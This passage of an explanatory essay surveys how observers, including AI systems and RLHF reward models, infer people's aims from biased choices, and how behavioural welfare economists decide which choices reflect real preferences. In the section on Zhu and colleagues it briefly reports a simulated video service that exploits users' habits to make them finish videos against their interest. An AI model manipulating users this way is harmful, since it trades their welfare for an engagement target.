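They also showed their program three walks by an agent, two to a doughnut shop and one to the café by the longer route. The program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. A model that didn't allow for impatience inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and could explain the trip to the café only as noise.

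Only the people who programmed a simulated agent know what it "really" prefers, so Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with human judgments. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. With a reported margin of error of seven points, this is compatible with an even split, but it shows that many people don't equate what someone chooses most often with what she wants most. In another experiment, 120 people who had previously seen the agent go to the café rated temptation as the best explanation for both Alice's lapse and Beth's detour. People who had no such background and wrote their own explanations more often mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences, and the program ranked the explanations similarly.

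The program avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result because it is limited to a few kinds of planner, none of which is indifferent to rewards or tries to minimise them. The match with human judges is evidence that people make similar assumptions about each other, but not that those assumptions are true. Evans and colleagues themselves wanted a better standard than human judgement.

### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

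A list of likely biases may leave out the one that matters. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. She underestimated how long the work would take. An observer who allowed only for impatience might instead conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and a computer trying to help her might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

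Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They used a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and predicts how someone will move. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they had to add assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This isn't enough, since someone who always seeks the worst outcome also plans consistently. So they added one of two further assumptions:

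- The observer knows what the person wants in some tasks. The network learns how she plans from those tasks, and the observer then uses it to infer her aims in others.
- The person is close to rational. The network starts out as a nearly rational planner, and then adjusts its account of her planning and of her aims together.

Researchers compared learning an agent's planner with assuming one, using simulated agents that were impatient, overconfident, underconfident or short-sighted. Learning the planner sometimes gave better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network only approximated a planner, and the errors this introduced were much larger than the benefit. An exact calculation based on a slightly wrong model of rationality did better, even when the observer knew some of the rewards in advance.

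Better networks could reduce that loss, so the experiment is weak evidence about what is possible in principle. The two extra assumptions would remain, and either can be false. Shah and colleagues grant that people probably have different biases in different tasks. We also rarely know what someone wants, even in a simple task. An experimenter can pay people to reach a target, as economists do, but must then assume that they care about the money.

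Learning someone's limits is much easier when her aims are already known. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) applies the idea behind resource rationality, treating odd behaviour as the best a person can do with a poor memory. Its simulated agent starts in a corridor and, to earn a reward, must look at an object in a room at one end and then go to the matching object at the other. At each step, the agent forgets each sighting of the object with a fixed probability.

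An agent with a perfect memory looks once and goes straight to the goal. An agent with a 40% chance of forgetting looks several times before it leaves, and one with a 70% chance sometimes turns back to check again. An agent that forgets everything immediately guesses without looking. An observer can use these differences to estimate the rate of forgetting. Zhu and colleagues' program began with eleven equally likely rates, from 0 to 100%, and after each move gave more weight to the rates that made that move likely. Its average error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and was less than one percentage point after 100.

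The program was given the map, the reward and the kind of memory failure, so it inferred the agent's memory limit, not its aim. In a real shop, a man who keeps returning to the same shelf might be forgetful, or he might enjoy browsing. Because the same model generated and interpreted the behaviour, the small error is the best we could expect, not an estimate of how well the method would work with people.

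Zhu and colleagues also simulated an assistant that used these estimates. It left agents with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful ones what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones where to go. The assistant was rewarded when the agent reached its goal, but a system with a different goal could use the same knowledge against people. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a video service that had information on both its users' preferences and the tricks that kept them watching. When the service was designed to get users to finish each video, they finished 77% of the videos but would have been better off doing something else. When it chose what they would enjoy most, they finished only 46% and were better off for watching.

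### Can a biased choice reveal more than a rational one?

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an observer who knows exactly how someone is biased can sometimes learn more about that person's aims than if the person were perfectly rational.

Chan and colleagues used simulated agents rather than real people so that they would know the true aims and could check the inferences against them. A rational planner values a situation by adding the reward of each action to the value of what is likely to follow, and taking the highest total. The researchers changed one part of this calculation at a time, producing agents that chose with random errors, overestimated their control over events, expected good outcomes too often, were averse to losses, or ignored anything more than a few steps ahead. In small random worlds with 64 possible reward functions, every bias except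 loss aversion could, at some strength, help an observer who knew the agent's bias identify its true reward function.

In one of their examples, a driver has to change lanes. If she plans far enough ahead, she merges between two other cars, however much she cares about speed. If she is short-sighted, she tries to overtake by going off the road when she cares enough about speed, and merges when she cares less. Only the short-sighted driver's behaviour therefore reveals how much she cares about speed. The observer started with four equally likely reward functions. It in effect narrowed them down to two after watching the driver with the shortest planning horizon, but learned practically nothing from the one with the longest.

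Random errors can be informative for a similar reason. If the woman at the snack table always took the snack she liked better, we would learn only which one she prefers, even after a hundred afternoons. If she is Boltzmann-rational and β is 1, she will take her preferred snack 60% of the time when the difference in utility is 0.4 and 95% of the time when the difference is 3, so we can also estimate how much more she likes it from how often she takes it.

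Chan and colleagues suggest that people might learn to act short-sightedly when they show a robot what they want. But their result depends on the bias making people with different aims behave differently, and strong biases often made them behave more alike. It also requires an observer who already knows what the bias is. The result therefore doesn't show that biased people are generally easy to understand.

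### When the assumed bias is wrong

Chan and colleagues also tested observers that treat a biased agent as Boltzmann-rational. The inferences were often so bad that the observer would have done better to keep its initial guesses and ignore the behaviour. In one case, an agent that could see only a few steps ahead went to a small nearby reward because it never noticed a larger one further away. The observer concluded that the distant reward couldn't be much larger.

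Suppose the woman at the snack table prefers fruit by 0.8 but takes chocolate nine times in ten because of temptation. An observer who knows nothing about temptation considers two hypotheses equally likely, that she prefers fruit by 0.8 and that she prefers chocolate by 0.8. With β at 1, each chocolate multiplies the odds that she prefers chocolate by exp(0.8), or about 2.2, and each fruit divides them by the same number. After ten afternoons, the odds are about 600 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer, and after twenty, about 360,000 to 1. Watching her has left the observer further from the truth than at the start, when the correct hypothesis had a probability of one half.

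In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer could avoid this by assuming the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength. An observer who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another also did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved two contrasting results about how accurate a model of a person must be to infer their aims. They measured a model's error by how far its predictions differ from what a person with given aims would actually do. The first result is that when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, even a tiny error in the model can lead to a huge error in the inferred aims. The proof uses a hypothetical person whose bias affects exactly the actions the observer happens to see and hardly any others. Real biases are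 unlikely to follow this pattern.

The second result excludes such cases by assuming that people's behaviour responds smoothly to their aims. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding has begun to draw someone away from vanilla, making it more rewarding still can't drive her back. On this assumption,

average squared error in the inferred aims ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

where c is larger when a small change in aims makes a clear difference to behaviour. If we halve the error in the model, we halve the largest error we can make about the aims, though the actual error needn't fall each time. Hong and colleagues found a navigation problem that violates the assumption. But in simulations with several biases, and in experiments with real people's demonstrations, small errors in the model didn't produce large errors about rewards.

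This is reassuring if the observer's model is nearly correct, but it is hard to know whether it is. The error in the second result is the difference between the person's behaviour and what the model predicts for someone with her true aims. The woman who prefers fruit by 0.8 takes chocolate 90% of the time, while the Boltzmann model predicts 31%, so the model is badly wrong. Yet an observer who is free to choose any utilities will infer that she prefers chocolate by 2.2, which predicts the 90% rate. A good fit to behaviour is therefore no evidence that the error is small. Hong and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the right model of the person, together with the data, would identify her aims uniquely.

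### Learning from ratings

Developers of language models infer aims from choices on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to a question and pick the better one. The developers fit a reward function to these choices and then train the model to write answers that score highly. They usually assume Boltzmann rationality with the same β for every comparison:

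P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

But a rater who falls for the Linda problem isn't making a random error, and most other raters will make the same one. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose lowering β for choices that look biased. Another language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the choice, and then

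β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (m − D)))

where m is the level of suspicion at which β is one half and k determines how sharply it falls. If k is 10 and m is 0.5, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02. When β is close to zero, the formula predicts something like a coin toss whatever the rewards are, so the choice has almost no influence on the reward function. D depends on the answer a rater picked and not just on the question, so someone who gets the Linda problem right still counts fully.

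Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to reveal biases. They paired a correct or least biased answer with a biased one and, instead of collecting ratings from people, marked the biased one as preferred three times out of four. In the larger of two data sets, a model trained on these pairs with a constant β gave the better answer to about 2% of new questions. With a varying β it did so for 67.6%, up from 42.4% before this training.

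These gains depended heavily on how often the judge recognised each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that it recognised more than 85% of the time, but barely changed for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. The method also discounts biased choices, whereas a model of temptation would use them as evidence of what the rater wants. It works if enough unbiased choices remain and the judge can recognise them.

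The judge's estimates therefore serve as a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. We can check them when a question has a correct answer, as Tversky and Kahneman thought the Linda problem did. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overruling people's stated preferences may be paternalistic, and reply that they do so only where a long line of experiments has found people to be less rational. That reply is weaker for ratings that express a taste or a value. If a rater prefers a cautious investment plan to one with a higher average return, a judge could call this loss aversion and discount it, even if the rater only wanted to avoid worrying about money.

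## If choices are biased, which of them show what a person really wants?

Suppose a new employee saves 3% of her salary if her pension form has 3% already ticked and 6% if it has 6% ticked, although she could easily tick another box. A model in which she keeps the default predicts her behaviour perfectly, but her employer can't use it to work out which default would be better for her. If she had saved 6% with either form, most economists would have taken this as evidence that 6% suits her. Instead, her choices are equally good evidence for both rates.

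*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses real cases of this kind. In one experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had been given the mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12. Everyone went home with either a mug or money, so it is hard to see why owning the mug for a few minutes should double its value. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack to arrive a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, than after lunch. Today's hunger is a poor reason for choosing next week's snack, but this doesn't show whether an apple or a Mars bar is the better choice.

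Economists usually count people as better off when they get what they prefer, and infer those preferences from their choices. Behavioural welfare economists try to repair or replace this approach for people whose choices conflict.

### Counting only the choices that agree

One answer is to trust people's choices wherever they agree and to say nothing where they don't. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner should ignore when judging the result. Defaults, the order of a list and the time of choosing are typical examples. They then define a ranking, P*:

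x P* y if the person never chooses y in any admissible situation where x is available

Suppose the employee never chooses to save nothing when she could save 3% or 6%, whatever the form suggests. Both rates rank above saving nothing. But she sometimes chooses 3% when 6% is available, and sometimes the reverse, so neither rate ranks above the other. The employer learns that she is better off in the scheme than out of it, but not which of the two rates to tick on the form.

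P* can leave a wide gap in its ranking. Suppose someone would behave like the median student in both versions of the mug experiment. In both, she prefers the mug to $3 and $8 to the mug. When she chooses between the mug and $5, she takes the money, but once she owns the mug, she won't sell it for $5. P* therefore doesn't rank the mug against any sum between $3.12 and $7.12.

This method requires distinguishing ancillary conditions from features of the options. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else chooses for a person. If a planner has to give her a red car or a green one, the colour still matters, so it belongs to the option. A box already ticked on a form matters only if she fills in the form herself, so it is an ancillary condition. We could instead treat "3% when 3% is ticked" and "3% when 6% is ticked" as different options. Her choices would then never conflict, but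 they would also give no guidance to anyone choosing for her. Bernheim and Rangel accept that economists may make this distinction differently.

P* can't rank options in a circle as long as a person always chooses something. If x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x, a person facing all three could not choose any of them, because she never chooses an option when one ranked above it is available. A planner who follows P* therefore can't become a money pump. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* ranks more pairs of options than any other ranking that never overrules a person's choices.

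P* never overrules a choice, so it can't be used to identify mistakes. Whichever rate the employee keeps counts as one of her best options. Similarly, if a shopper buys strawberry jam when it is the only flavour on offer but buys nothing when there are thirty, P* leaves open whether buying nothing was her best choice from the larger display or whether thirty flavours overwhelmed her and she would have been happier with strawberry.

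Bernheim and Rangel let economists shrink the gaps by excluding some situations from the ones that count, which they call the welfare-relevant domain. If the form with 3% ticked listed the other rates on the back, and the employee never turned it over, we could reasonably exclude that choice, and 6% would then rank above 3%. An exclusion is harder to justify when someone plans to eat an apple and then picks the Mars bar, because the person's choices can't show whether to trust the plan or the later choice. One economist may trust the plan because it was made at a distance from temptation. Another may trust the later choice because people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is close.

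### Removing the mistakes

Many behavioural economists want to work out what a person would have chosen if nothing had distorted her reasoning. Hausman calls this "preference purification".

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler argued for "nudges", which change how people see their options without changing the options. In their best-known example, customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there, so she can't avoid influencing them. Sunstein and Thaler said she should try to make the customers better off by the customers' own judgement. They described bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

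This standard works well for some choices. Competing energy companies sell the same electricity under different tariffs, and when the tariffs are complicated, customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and his co-authors agree that we can reasonably call this a mistake, because we can rank the tariffs objectively by the size of the bill, and hardly anybody wants to pay more for the same thing. But no such ranking exists for apples and Mars bars. A worker could know everything about both snacks and reason without error, yet still find that the chocolate appeals to her more when she is hungry. Since her reasoning has no errors to correct, we can't find out which snack she really prefers by correcting it.

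Infante and colleagues argue that preference purification hides this problem by assuming an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent's consistent preferences count as the person's own. Hunger, framing and lack of attention belong to the shell, which keeps the agent from getting what it wants. Economists assume that the inner agent has consistent preferences about mugs and snacks, but nobody explains how it came to have them or offers a psychological account of the agent. The objection resembles the one to Davidson's divided mind, except that here one of the parts is perfectly rational and has all the authority.

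A defender could answer that "what she would choose without errors" only describes a standard, and that nothing in her head needs to match it. *The Econ within or the Econ above* develops a similar reply by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. If purified preferences only have to be structurally rational, we needn't suppose that any part of her reasons perfectly. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't provide the missing preferences, because the employee would be equally coherent whether she always saved 3% or always saved 6%.

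Hausman has also resisted the objection. In *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante and his co-authors acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. He accepts purification as a way to measure welfare but has serious reservations about nudges as policy. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2025), Hausman still holds that a diner's choice shouldn't depend on how prominently the cafeteria displays a dish, and that a mug shouldn't double in value when someone receives it. Both claims are about what counts as a good reason, so we can accept them without believing in an inner agent. They imply that something has gone wrong in these cases, but they don't identify which choice to correct.

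According to *Process rationality and human wellbeing*, two other critics, Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, find it odd that economists should reject rational choice theory as a description of people's choices but keep it as a standard for them. The two positions are consistent, since people's mistakes in arithmetic don't refute arithmetic. But the experiments that refuted the description can't support the standard, so anyone who wants to overrule people's choices for failing to meet the standard has to defend it separately.

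### Valuing opportunity

Robert Sugden, one of the three critics, had proposed in 2004 that economists stop using preferences as the measure. On his opportunity criterion, what matters is whether a person can get whatever she might want, not whether she gets what she prefers. She has more opportunity if she can still choose everything she could before and something else. A student who can keep her mug or sell it for $5 has more opportunity than one who has to keep it, and we can say so without knowing what the mug is "really" worth to her. Sugden showed that competitive markets do well by this standard even when consumers' preferences are incoherent, because they leave people free to make any trade that others are willing to make with them.

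The criterion accommodates people whose tastes change from one moment to the next, without anyone having to decide which of their tastes are authentic. But it can't help the employer choose between the two forms, because both offer the same savings rates and so give the employee the same opportunities. The same goes for any two ways of arranging a cafeteria counter. The criterion also can't compare two sets of options when each contains something the other lacks, unless we add some way of weighing the differences.

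A more serious difficulty is that some people want fewer options. Someone trying to eat less may be glad when the shop next to her office stops selling doughnuts, though by Sugden's standard she has lost an opportunity. Sugden considers a person responsible for all her choices, whenever she makes them, so he doesn't favor her wish in the morning to diet over her wish in the afternoon for a doughnut. He has also questioned how many people really want protection from themselves. There may be few, but his criterion treats the removal of a temptation as a loss for them even though they consider it a gain.

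### Three tests for choices that could be better

Bernheim wrote in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that he no longer held all his earlier views on the subject, but he has kept the idea of a welfare-relevant domain. Bernheim and colleagues, who ran the large set of experiments on Oprea's problem, ask what evidence could justify excluding a choice from that domain. They call such a choice "improvable", meaning that a planner with the chooser's information, full knowledge of her aims and perfect powers of calculation would have chosen differently.

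They avoid the word "mistake" because a choice can be improvable without being one. If a woman uses a shortcut to choose a phone contract because comparing them all would take more time than it is worth, she makes no mistake by the standards of resource rationality, even though a planner who could compare them all instantly would have picked a better one.

Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of detecting improvable choices:

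- Check whether the person understood her options.
- Ask how confident she is in her choice.
- See whether people behave the same way in a similar task where that behaviour is plainly an error. Oprea used this method to argue that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake.

Their main experiment had 999 participants, who each made 20 choices. In some, they chose between a sure sum and a chance of $30, such as $23 for certain or an 80% chance of $30. In others, the experimenters divided both probabilities by five, so this example became a 20% chance of $23 or a 16% chance of $30. The sure sum was $1 above the gamble's average payoff about half the time and $1 below it otherwise, so someone who cared only about averages would have taken the safer option in about half of the choices. In the tasks without risk, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, but participants had to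 work out that amount from a formula such as 0.8 × $30.

Participants who had to describe their options before choosing took a sure sum over a gamble in 74% of their choices. The safer option's share was 15 percentage points lower after the experimenters divided the probabilities. Expected utility theory doesn't allow that difference, and it can hardly explain such caution when the stakes are so small. The three methods gave different answers about whether these two patterns were errors.

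| Method | Evidence | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | People who described the options correctly took the sure sum 75% of the time, and those who didn't took it 67% of the time | Misunderstanding doesn't cause the patterns |
| Confidence | People whose confidence was below 50 out of 100 took the safer option 43% of the time, and the rest took it 78% of the time | The choices that lack the patterns are the improvable ones |
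| Similar task | People chose the counterpart of the sure sum 64% of the time when there was no risk, and the sure sum 76% of the time when there was | The patterns are errors |

The check on understanding is the simplest of the three but also the narrowest. When the options involved no risk, so that one answer was correct, about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had described both options correctly. Some of them may have distrusted their own arithmetic and preferred the option that needed none.

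The comparison with a similar task is unreliable because people sometimes mistook the task without risk for a gamble, as in the dispute over Oprea's mirrors. Participants wrongly described about one in eight of these tasks as risky, and in those they chose the counterpart of the sure sum 71% of the time. When they didn't make this mistake, they chose it 53% of the time, close to the correct 50%.

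### What does low confidence mean?

To find out why people lacked confidence, Bernheim and colleagues asked another 600 participants to rate eight possible reasons. For half of the risky choices, the top reason was that the option they had picked might turn out badly. Reasons that suggest a possible error, such as not understanding the options or relying on a doubtful shortcut, were the top reason for only 22% of risky choices but 52% of choices without risk. The confidence question therefore seems to measure different things in different tasks, since someone who says she isn't confident about a gamble may simply mean that she could lose it.

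Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, dispute this. They think people understand the question but find it hard to decide what they want when they don't know what they will win. They repeated the survey with 206 people and added a follow-up question for the 303 cases where the uncertain payoff was the top reason. People could answer either that they didn't know how much money they would get, or that not knowing this made them unsure which option they preferred. They chose the second answer in 74% of cases. Enke and Graeber also looked at 948 of the gambles in Peterson and colleagues' collection, where each person had made the same choice five times. More people contradicted themselves when a gamble's payoffs varied more, which suggests that such choices really are harder.

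The follow-up question offered only two answers, and the second includes the first, so someone who meant a little of each would probably pick the second. Still, a three-to-one majority is good evidence that many people weren't just reporting that gambles are risky. Enke and Graeber were replying to an earlier draft, and the March 2026 version doesn't discuss their survey.

Even if Enke and Graeber are right about what people mean, confidence wouldn't reliably identify mistakes, and they don't claim that it would. They imagine someone who isn't sure how much she dislikes risk but makes the best choice she can. They argue that even a perfectly sophisticated planner with the same information would choose as she did. But Bernheim and colleagues define the planner as also having full knowledge of her aims. If her exact attitude to risk is one of those aims, the planner knows something she doesn't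 and might improve on her choice. The two sides therefore differ partly over whether there is a fact about what she wants that she hasn't discovered, which a survey about confidence can't settle.

The exchange doesn't settle whether small-scale caution is a mistake either. All three methods can only give grounds for excluding a choice, so a choice that passes the test may still be a bad one. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that two of the methods are unreliable and the third misses too much, and they call for better methods.

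### How weak a norm would do?

A purely descriptive model can predict that the employee will keep whichever rate the form suggests. To call this a problem, we have to add the hardly controversial norm that a ticked box is no reason to save more. If we know that the energy customer wants to pay as little as possible, it is a fact that her tariff doesn't achieve this. To call it a mistake, we need only the modest norm that people should take the available means to their ends. But we attributed that aim to her because nearly everyone has it. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that her bills alone could equally well be those of someone who likes expensive electricity.

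Coherence alone is a weak norm because it can show that a set of choices contains a problem without showing where. It is much more useful when the person's aim is obvious. For example, the students who took the worse pair of Tversky and Kahneman's gambles made a mistake if they preferred more money to less. In the cases of the mug and the snack, no aim is obvious enough to support such a judgment.

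We could also let people judge their own choices later. In a 2022 experiment, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which axioms they wanted their choices to satisfy, then gave them lotteries that might lead them to break those axioms. When people saw the conflict, many changed their choices to fit the axiom. This is much better evidence of a mistake than a psychologist's opinion, because people had chosen the standard themselves. But Allais considered the same kind of conflict carefully and kept his choices.

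Later judgements can be as unstable as the choices they are supposed to correct. When people say how satisfied they are with their lives, their answers depend on what they are thinking about at the time. A pensioner may regret having saved so little partly because she no longer remembers how tight money was at thirty. One sensible precaution is to vary the irrelevant details of the later question too. If the employee sees both forms and an estimate of her pension, and then picks 6% whichever box is ticked, we have some reason to prefer that answer to her earlier ones. We still have to assume that an informed and stable judgement reflects what she wants better than a quick one.

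The strongest norm is an independent standard of well-being, which could count against even a coherent choice that a person never regrets. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* presumes in favour of people's own choices but would let evidence about welfare rebut that presumption. For example, a choice may lead to early death or serious illness and give too little in return on any plausible view of a good life. The case for calling such a choice a mistake is strong when the person didn't know the risk. But suppose someone understands exactly what sugary drinks will do to her health and still thinks the pleasure is worth it. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could prove her wrong, because she already accepts every fact we might cite. To call her choice a mistake, we would need to argue that health matters more than she thinks it does.

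The employer could avoid taking a position by printing the form with no box ticked and making every new employee choose. That would remove the influence of the default, but a blank form is still one way of presenting the options. If the employee then picked 4%, we would need another reason to call that her real preference and not just a third answer besides the other two.
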